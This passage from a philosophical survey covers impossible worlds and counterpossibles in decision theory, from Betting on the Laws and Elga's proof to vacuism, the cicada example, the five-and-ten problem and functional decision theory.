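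This has problems of its own. If L holds in this world, then the claim that L holds in this world is true at every possible world, so some theories of probability would give that claim probability 1. The scientist also has a counterpart who lives in a world with a miracle and denies the laws of our world. She loses the bet, even though she can rightly complain that the laws she denied are false in her world.

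Someone could also insist that the bet is on L itself, with no reference to the actual world. Williamson and Sandgren then deny that it is a genuine decision, because the true dependency hypothesis would vary with what she does. With impossible worlds, they can treat both bets as genuine decisions and give the same answer to each. They don't choose between the two repairs.

### Betting on the past

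Keeping the past and the laws fixed creates a different problem. In another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Past, P is the proposition that the universe was in a certain state at some past time and that the actual laws are L. You know that the past and the laws determine that you take bet A2 if P is true and bet A1 if P is false.

| Bet | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | −1 |
| A2 | 2 | −10 |

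You can't influence the past or the laws, and on Nolan's view neither would have been different if you had chosen differently. So P and not-P are suitable dependency hypotheses. A1 is better than A2 by 8 if P is true and by 9 if P is false, so CDT recommends A1 whatever your credence in P. Yet everyone who takes A1 loses 1, while everyone who takes A2 wins 2. No one wins the prize of 10 for taking A1 when P is true, because P is false whenever someone takes A1.

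The scientist can face the same problem. Suppose a physicist tells her that L, if true, determines that she won't endorse it. With Nolan's worlds, endorsing L still has an expected utility of 0.99, although she now knows that L is false if she endorses it.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, had already proposed a rule for such cases, called selective causal decision theory. For each act, you ignore any dependency hypothesis under which you know the act would break the laws. You then rescale your credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1, and calculate expected utility as usual. Only not-P remains for A1, so A1 is worth −1, while only P remains for A2, so A2 is worth 2. Under this rule, the scientist who has heard from the physicist should deny L, because denying it is worth 0.01 and endorsing it is worth 0.

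In Newcomb's problem you don't know that any outcome would break the laws, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule changes nothing and you take both boxes. Believing in determinism isn't enough to make the rule apply, because you usually don't know which of your acts the past and the laws rule out. They say they ignore an outcome because it is futile to try to bring it about, not because the act is bad news. They leave open how sure you have to be before you ignore an outcome. If you are only 99 per cent sure of what P determines, a rule that requires certainty still recommends A1, while one with a lower threshold recommends A2.

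James Joyce and others say instead that these cases aren't real decisions. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a choice among three acts, where each of three hypotheses rules out exactly one act. Two acts remain possible whichever hypothesis is true, so there still seems to be something to decide. One act pays 100 under the hypothesis that rules it out and nothing under the other two. Under their rule, that act is worth 0 and the other two acts are worth 10 each.

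However, the rule can undo the repair. In another of Schwarz's cases, you have strong evidence both for L and for a claim about the early universe, and together they entail that you will accept their conjunction. You can accept or reject it, and you want to be right. Suppose your credence in the conjunction is 0.98. Schwarz thinks you should accept it, and using Nolan's worlds without the rule gives the same answer, since accepting is worth 0.98 and rejecting is worth 0.02. But rejecting the conjunction when it is true would break the laws. If you follow the rule and ignore that outcome, rejecting is worth 1 and accepting is worth 0.98. Evidential decision theory has the same problem, since rejecting the conjunction guarantees that you are right.

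Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, has a different objection to combining the rule with Nolan's worlds. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads. Let Q be the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that you won't raise your arm. You are certain of determinism. Raising your arm wins $1 if Q is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if Q is true and the coin landed tails. Since Q is false if you raise your arm and true if you don't, raising it gives you a 0.4 chance of winning and keeping it down gives you a 0.6 chance. Kment concludes that you should keep it down.

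You could lawfully win or lose with either act, so if the rule only excludes outcomes like winning or losing, it excludes nothing here. The value of raising your arm is then 0.4 higher than that of keeping it down. Sandgren and Williamson's formula excludes combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses, so it does exclude one combination for each act. But it still doesn't secure the verdict. With credence 0.5 in Q, for example, the value of raising your arm is 4/7 and that of keeping it down is 3/7.

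### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the conflict affects a very large class of theories, which he calls suppositional theories. They value an act by averaging the values of possible worlds, weighted by your probabilities for those worlds on the supposition that you perform the act. Evidential decision theory and the best-known forms of CDT all work this way, but they use different kinds of supposition.

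Let D be a deterministic theory to which you give a probability above one half. Let H be a proposition about the state of the world at the start of 1900, which is true if that state, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. A1 is raising your hand and A2 is not raising it. You have the same probabilities in two decision problems:

- In Betting on the Laws, raising your hand endorses D and not raising it denies D. You get 1 for being right, and you should choose A1.
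- In Newcomb on the Past, you get M if H is true and a further T if you don't raise your hand, where M and T are positive. You have no influence over H, so the usual reasoning for taking two boxes favours A2.

On the supposition that you perform each act, a theory gives the following probabilities:

| Supposed act | H and D | H and not-D | not-H and D | not-H and not-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | a | b | 0 | c |
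| A2 | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because no possible world combines those facts. When D is true, you raise your hand if and only if H is true. Each row adds up to 1.

1. To favour A1 in Betting on the Laws, the theory must make a greater than d + f.
2. To favour A2 in Newcomb on the Past, it must make M(a + b) less than Md + T, and so a + b − d less than T/M.
3. This has to hold however small T/M is, so a + b is at most d, and a is at most d − b.
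4. Therefore d + f is less than d − b, and f + b is less than 0. But probabilities can't be negative.

Including impossible worlds would replace both zeros with positive probabilities. There are impossible worlds where you keep your hand down although H and D are true, and others where you raise it although D is true and H is false. Each row could then repeat your original probabilities, for example 0.5, 0.005, 0.49 and 0.005. Endorsing D would be worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01, and in Newcomb on the Past, keeping your hand down would be better by T. The theory would then give both answers that causal decision theorists want.

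Elga mentions both Nolan's semantics and the proposal about the actual world as ways out. He warns that both give up fairly basic assumptions of the framework, and says their appeal depends on whether anyone can build alternative foundations for them. In Elga's framework, propositions are sets of possible worlds and values attach to possible worlds, so a theory with impossible worlds needs replacements for both. Developing these includes answering Schwarz's question about how to value contradictory outcomes.

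The proof supports impossible worlds only if you want both answers. Elga counts Sandgren and Williamson's rule as a way of rejecting the second, since it ignores some outcomes that the reasoning for A2 relies on. So their full theory uses impossible worlds to keep the past and the laws fixed, but gives up one of the verdicts this makes possible. Someone who finds A1 absurd in Betting on the Past may not want that verdict anyway, in which case the proof gives them no reason to accept impossible worlds.

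Schwarz leans towards both answers, though he has no strong intuitions about the past case. But in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021) he says the response that uses impossible worlds has "other costs." He is tempted to think there is no fact of the matter about what you should do in either case, because the operation of supposing that you perform an act may be undefined for the propositions involved.

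### Replies that use only possible worlds

Kment keeps the past and the laws fixed by assessing each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything your decision doesn't affect. In Betting on the Past, if A1 is compatible with the past and the laws, then P is false, so A1 is worth −1. By the same reasoning, A2 is worth 2. In Betting on the Laws, if assuming that you could endorse L or deny it leaves your credence in L unchanged, then endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01.

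But that assumption can change your credence. In one of Kment's cases, you have credence 0.6 that L is true and determines that you deny it, 0.1 that L is true and determines that you endorse it, and 0.3 that L is false and the laws don't determine your choice. Endorsing L is compatible with the last two possibilities, so it is worth 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Denying L is compatible with the first and third, so it is worth 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. You should therefore deny L even though your credence in it is 0.7. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it conflicts with Williamson and Sandgren's principle that no decision theory should recommend betting against your credences.

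Kment also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if you are certain that facts outside your influence determine your choice. Suppose you think the million is as likely to be there as not. If you are certain that nothing determines your choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that something does, the values change to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Kment accepts this change because you can now infer a lot about what the predictor did from the assumption that you could take one box.

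In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara proposes that context determines what stays fixed. Each decision raises a question about causal background facts, and the answer must be the same in the nearest worlds as in ours. In Betting on the Laws the question is whether L is true, so L stays fixed and you should endorse it. In Newcomb's problem the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so you should take both boxes. Betting on the Past raises two questions, one about the past and one that also concerns the laws, and you can't hold both answers fixed. McNamara therefore allows every ordering of the relevant possible worlds by similarity. The resulting theory agrees with evidential decision theory in this case and recommends the bet you would expect to win if you took it.

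Elga suggested that what we hold fixed might vary between decisions, but he thought it would be hard to say how, especially for choices that combine features of both problems. McNamara's answer depends heavily on which questions count. If we held fixed whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem is accurate, we would have an argument for taking one box. McNamara excludes that question because its answer isn't causally independent of what you do.

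Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep both of the answers in Elga's proof by rejecting a different assumption, that you start with the same probabilities in both problems. As you deliberate and become more inclined towards an act, you gain evidence about what the laws and the past determine, which can change the expected utilities of your options. Fusco compares the laws to a very accurate predictor, so becoming more confident that you will raise your hand also makes you more confident that the laws and the past determine that you will. Because the two problems offer different rewards, deliberation can lead you to different probabilities in each. Fusco argues that a causal decision theorist therefore need not evaluate both problems with the same probabilities.

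## Suppositions that are themselves impossible, from prime numbers to programs

The suppositions in Nolan's chapter are ordinary, such as someone leaving an umbrella in a bar or swinging a hammer. These things could have happened, and only the worlds Nolan uses to evaluate the suppositions are impossible. A counterpossible, by contrast, is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true, as in Nolan's sentences about 27 × 4 being 131.

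### Are all counterpossibles true?

Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true, because no possible world makes its antecedent true. The standard example against it comes from Nolan's 1997 paper. It seems false that if Hobbes had squared the circle in secret, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared, and true that if he had, they would not have cared. But squaring the circle is impossible, so under vacuism both conditionals are true.

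Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends vacuism (this is not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren). One of his arguments starts from the standard idea that the semantic value of a sentence A is |A|, the set of possible worlds where it is true. The value of "if A, then B" should depend only on the worlds where A is true and on which of them also make B true:

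|if A, then B| = f(|A|, |A| ∩ |B|).

If A is impossible, both sets are empty whatever B is, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value. "If A, then A" is always true, even when A is impossible, so every counterpossible is true.

A shorter argument uses the principle that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. An impossible A could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is. It follows that every counterpossible is true.

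The second argument also matters for Nolan's chapter, even though his antecedents are possible. Under determinism, the man with the hammer could not have swung it without some difference in the past or the laws. Williamson's principle then implies that the past or the laws would have been different if he had swung it. Nolan denies this, so he has to reject the principle for ordinary antecedents as well as impossible ones.

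In *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2017), Berto, French and colleagues reply on behalf of what they call the common-sense view. They keep the closest-worlds rule but let the closest worlds be impossible. The sentence about the caring children is then false in the usual way, because the children don't care in some of the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle. On this semantics |A| leaves out something relevant, since two impossible antecedents can hold at different impossible worlds. The shorter argument fails too, because A can be true without B at an impossible world even if this happens at no possible world.

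Timothy Williamson accepts that impossible worlds make his premises easier to deny. He defends the orthodox theory largely by arguing that it is simpler and that we can explain away the apparent counterexamples. He thinks we rely on a fallible heuristic that treats two conditionals with the same antecedent and contradictory consequents as incompatible, which is correct only when the antecedent is possible. The heuristic explains why we reject one of the sentences about Hobbes, but not why we reject that one rather than the other. We choose between them by imagining a secret proof and children who never hear of it, and an opponent of vacuism can say that this is how we find out which counterpossibles are true.

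Some objections to vacuism fail. One is that vacuism makes "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" true, so Andrew Wiles could have used it to prove the theorem in a line. Timothy Williamson replies in *Counterpossibles* that a proof can't rely on a claim just because it is true. The claim has to be an axiom, have been proved already, or follow clearly from earlier steps.

### If 13 were not prime

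*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2017) uses counterpossibles to describe how a mathematical fact can help explain a physical one. Two kinds of North American cicada have life cycles of 13 and 17 years. In the usual explanation, ecological constraints limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and a prime number of years helps the cicadas avoid predators that also appear periodically. A 14-year cicada would overlap with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 and 14 years, but a 13-year cicada would overlap only with those on cycles of 1 and 13 years.

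So if 13 had the factors 2 and 6 as well as 1 and 13, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. Baron and colleagues evaluate this in three steps:

1. Change the arithmetic as little as possible. If everything else stayed the same there would be a contradiction, because 2 × 6 is 12. They therefore replace multiplication with a function that gives the same results everywhere, except that it takes 2 and 6 to 13.
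2. Keep the correspondence between numbers and the cicadas' life cycles in years. A 13-year period can then be divided into two-year or six-year segments.
3. Work out what follows. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle now overlap with predators on two-year and six-year cycles, so they don't evolve that cycle.

The method doesn't make every such conditional true. If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be even worse, and 13 would still be a good choice. If 13 had the extra factors 19 and 23, nothing would change, because the ecological constraints rule out predators with such long cycles.

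As with Nolan's causal counterfactuals, the main task is deciding what to hold fixed. Baron and colleagues hold fixed only the correspondence between numbers and cicada years. If we held fixed every correspondence between numbers and physical things, a change in arithmetic might turn the inverse square law into something like an inverse cube law, and there would be no galaxies or cicadas.

The new multiplication also changes more than the factors of 13. Ordinarily 2 × (2 × 3) equals (2 × 2) × 3, but now 2 × (2 × 3) is 13 and (2 × 2) × 3 is 12. Multiplication is also no longer repeated addition, since six twos still add up to 12. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* raises an objection of this kind, that the proposal changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers.

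In reply to related worries, Baron and colleagues say that 13 would keep many of its other properties, and that we can stipulate that we are talking about 13. They also say we needn't remove every contradiction, only those that matter to the question. When we suppose that Suzy didn't throw a rock, we don't ask how her arm stayed still. This is close to Nolan's point that we mostly ignore how the swing of the hammer would have emerged from the man's brain. But it helps less here, because the cicada case depends on whether six two-year periods make 13 years.

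Baron and colleagues assume that the cicada counterfactual is true and ask what we must hold fixed to get that result. Bernstein (2016), in *Omission Impossible*, argues that impossible events can be causally relevant. Suppose Walter bets you $1,000 that you can't state a true contradiction, and you fail. Bernstein thinks that if you hadn't failed to state a true contradiction, you wouldn't have lost the money, so your failure is causally relevant to the loss. We can't attribute the loss to a more ordinary failure instead, such as not understanding logic, because you might understand logic perfectly well and take the bet to spare Walter's feelings.

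A vacuist can agree that Bernstein's sentence is true, so the example counts against vacuism only if some similar sentence is false. Bernstein offers one: if a mathematician hadn't failed to square the circle, the school bus would not have stayed yellow. Even if that sentence is false, a sceptic about impossible causes can say that you lost the money because you accepted a bet you couldn't win.

Wilson (2018), in *Metaphysical Causation*, argues more broadly that grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds, is a type of causation. Many of his examples need no impossible antecedent, such as the claim that if Socrates had not existed, the set whose only member is Socrates would not have existed. Others may need one, such as the claim that if God had not desired something, it would not have been good. Nolan's 2017 chapter doesn't argue that mathematical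 or metaphysical facts make a causal difference, and his theory of causal counterfactuals about things like umbrellas and hammers doesn't depend on that claim.

### Programs that reason about their own output

If an agent is a fixed, deterministic program, its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. The computer running the program could have malfunctioned and printed something else, but the program itself could not have had a different output on that input. "If it had output something else" is therefore a counterpossible. Suppositions of this kind are called logical counterfactuals, and a program needs them if it chooses by comparing what would happen under each of its candidate outputs.

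*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to show how this can go wrong. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever amount the agent picks. The agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I output 5, I get x, and if I output 10, I get y." If it finds one where x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

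The agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems that it should find no such proof and take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, it gets 5, and if it outputs 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find a proof and output 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
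3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own proof system can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P," it can prove P.
5. So P is provable, and the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error, and more thinking won't help it. Demski and Garrabrant admit they rigged the example slightly, by making $5 the response to a proof and $10 the default. Conditional probability doesn't solve the problem either, because if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it does is 0/0.

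Vacuism doesn't help the agent. Since the agent in fact outputs 5, vacuism makes it true that if it had output 10, it would have got 0, and also that it would have got 10. Timothy Williamson's reply about Fermat doesn't help either, because this agent has a proof of the bad conditional.

A non-vacuist can say that the closest impossible worlds keep the universe's payment rule, so the agent would have got 10 if it had output 10. This is the answer we want, but something like Nolan's deviation problem now arises within mathematics. The agent outputs 10 only if it finds no suitable proof. If it had output 10, would there have been no such proof, or would the agent have ignored the one it found? A theory of logical counterfactuals has to specify which facts change along with the output.

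### What functional decision theory needs

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, build a theory of rational choice on suppositions of this kind. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Suppose you and an exact psychological twin must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000, and if you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, since your choice has no effect on your twin's. FDT recommends cooperating, because you both run the same function and a different output would change both choices.

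Yudkowsky and Soares would like a formal operation that takes any logical sentence, supposes it true, and gives the resulting probabilities of everything else. They say it is not clear how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing how a change in the function's output would affect everything else. The agent then intervenes on the output, much as Woodward intervenes on a variable in a causal model. Researchers have established methods for learning causal structure from observation and experiment, but none for learning this wider kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as its "main drawback" compared with CDT.

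*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Benjamin Levinstein, says that a full version of FDT also needs a notion of similarity between algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier tried both graphs and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, but weaker for one that can prove it, as in the five-and-ten problem.

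More recent work also assumes the dependence instead of deriving it. Classical game theory assumes that if one player changed policy, the others would keep theirs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption and builds possible functional relations between the agents into the method for evaluating changes of policy. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But this kind of equilibrium assumes that everyone agrees on how to evaluate the counterfactuals, so it doesn't give an agent a way to discover which choices depend on which.

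### Newcomb's problem under both kinds of supposition

Nolan does not discuss programs, but we can compare his counterfactuals with the ones FDT uses in Newcomb's problem. The set-up is as before, and p is your probability that the opaque box contains the million.

| | Nolan's causal counterfactuals | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What you suppose | You take one box, or both | Your decision function outputs "one box," or "both" |
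| Yesterday's prediction | Stays as it actually was | Varies with the output |
| Value of one box | $1,000,000 × p | $990,000 |
| Value of both boxes | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $11,000 |

The prediction is part of the past, so Nolan's conditions hold it fixed, and taking both boxes gains $1,000 whatever p is. Under FDT, a different output would almost certainly have come with a different prediction, so taking one box is the better choice.

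Evidential decision theory gives the same two values as FDT, but the theories differ in other cases. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Under the standard version of evidential decision theory, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence that you have the lesion. Under FDT, you may as well smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of your decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if a predictor has modelled that function, the prediction does depend on its output.

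Letting the past vary is harder to accept when you can see what happened. In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. If the past is held fixed, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000. Under FDT, you should still take only one. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this on the grounds that people who would take one box nearly always find the million there, while people who would take both nearly always find that box empty. This shows that being disposed to take one box makes you richer. A causal decision theorist can agree and still say that, once you are looking at the million, you gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

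Impossible worlds don't settle this disagreement. Suppose the predictor ran your program yesterday and it output "both." In one impossible world, yesterday's run is unchanged, as Nolan requires, but the same program outputs "one box" today. In another, which is the one FDT needs, both runs output "one box" and the past is different. If we suppose a change in the function itself, Nolan's conditions don't directly determine which world is closer, because they start from the time of a particular event and a mathematical fact has no such time.

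Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* brings the two literatures together and argues that FDT often doesn't need counterpossibles. "My algorithm" can mean either the particular function I actually use, which could not have had a different output, or whichever function I use, which could have been a different one. If I had used a function that takes a single box, the predictor would probably have foreseen that, so the second reading also favours taking one box. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people better, since few of us know what our decision algorithm is.

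The second reading doesn't obviously work for the twins, because if you had used a different algorithm, your twin might still have used the old one. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* draws a similar distinction. An agent that imagines changing its own physical workings takes one box if the predictor scans those workings, but it cooperates with another agent only if the change would physically cause the other to cooperate. An agent that imagines a shared algorithm giving a different output can cooperate without that causal link.

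Kocurek accepts that the first reading may suit artificial agents that can inspect their own source code. Such an agent might be certain that it would run the same algorithm whatever that algorithm output. Kocurek points out that this violates the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which puts every possible world closer than any impossible one. "The algorithm I use, whichever it is, picks one box" could have been true, because the agent could have used another algorithm. But the agent evaluates this supposition at impossible worlds, where its actual algorithm has an output it could not have had. Nolan also evaluates a possible supposition at impossible worlds in his hammer example.

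Kocurek also answers a worry from Schwarz that supposing an impossibility might break the rules of probability. If you suppose that a sentence and its negation are both true, each seems to get probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" need not mean what it means in the theorist's statement of those rules. We can then understand supposing a contradiction as reinterpreting the agent's words, and the theorist's probabilities still add up. This also suggests how an agent could find out which counterpossibles are true: try reinterpretations that make the antecedent true, and check whether they also make the consequent true. Kocurek admits that context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable, so a program can't yet use this method to work out what else would change if its output were different.
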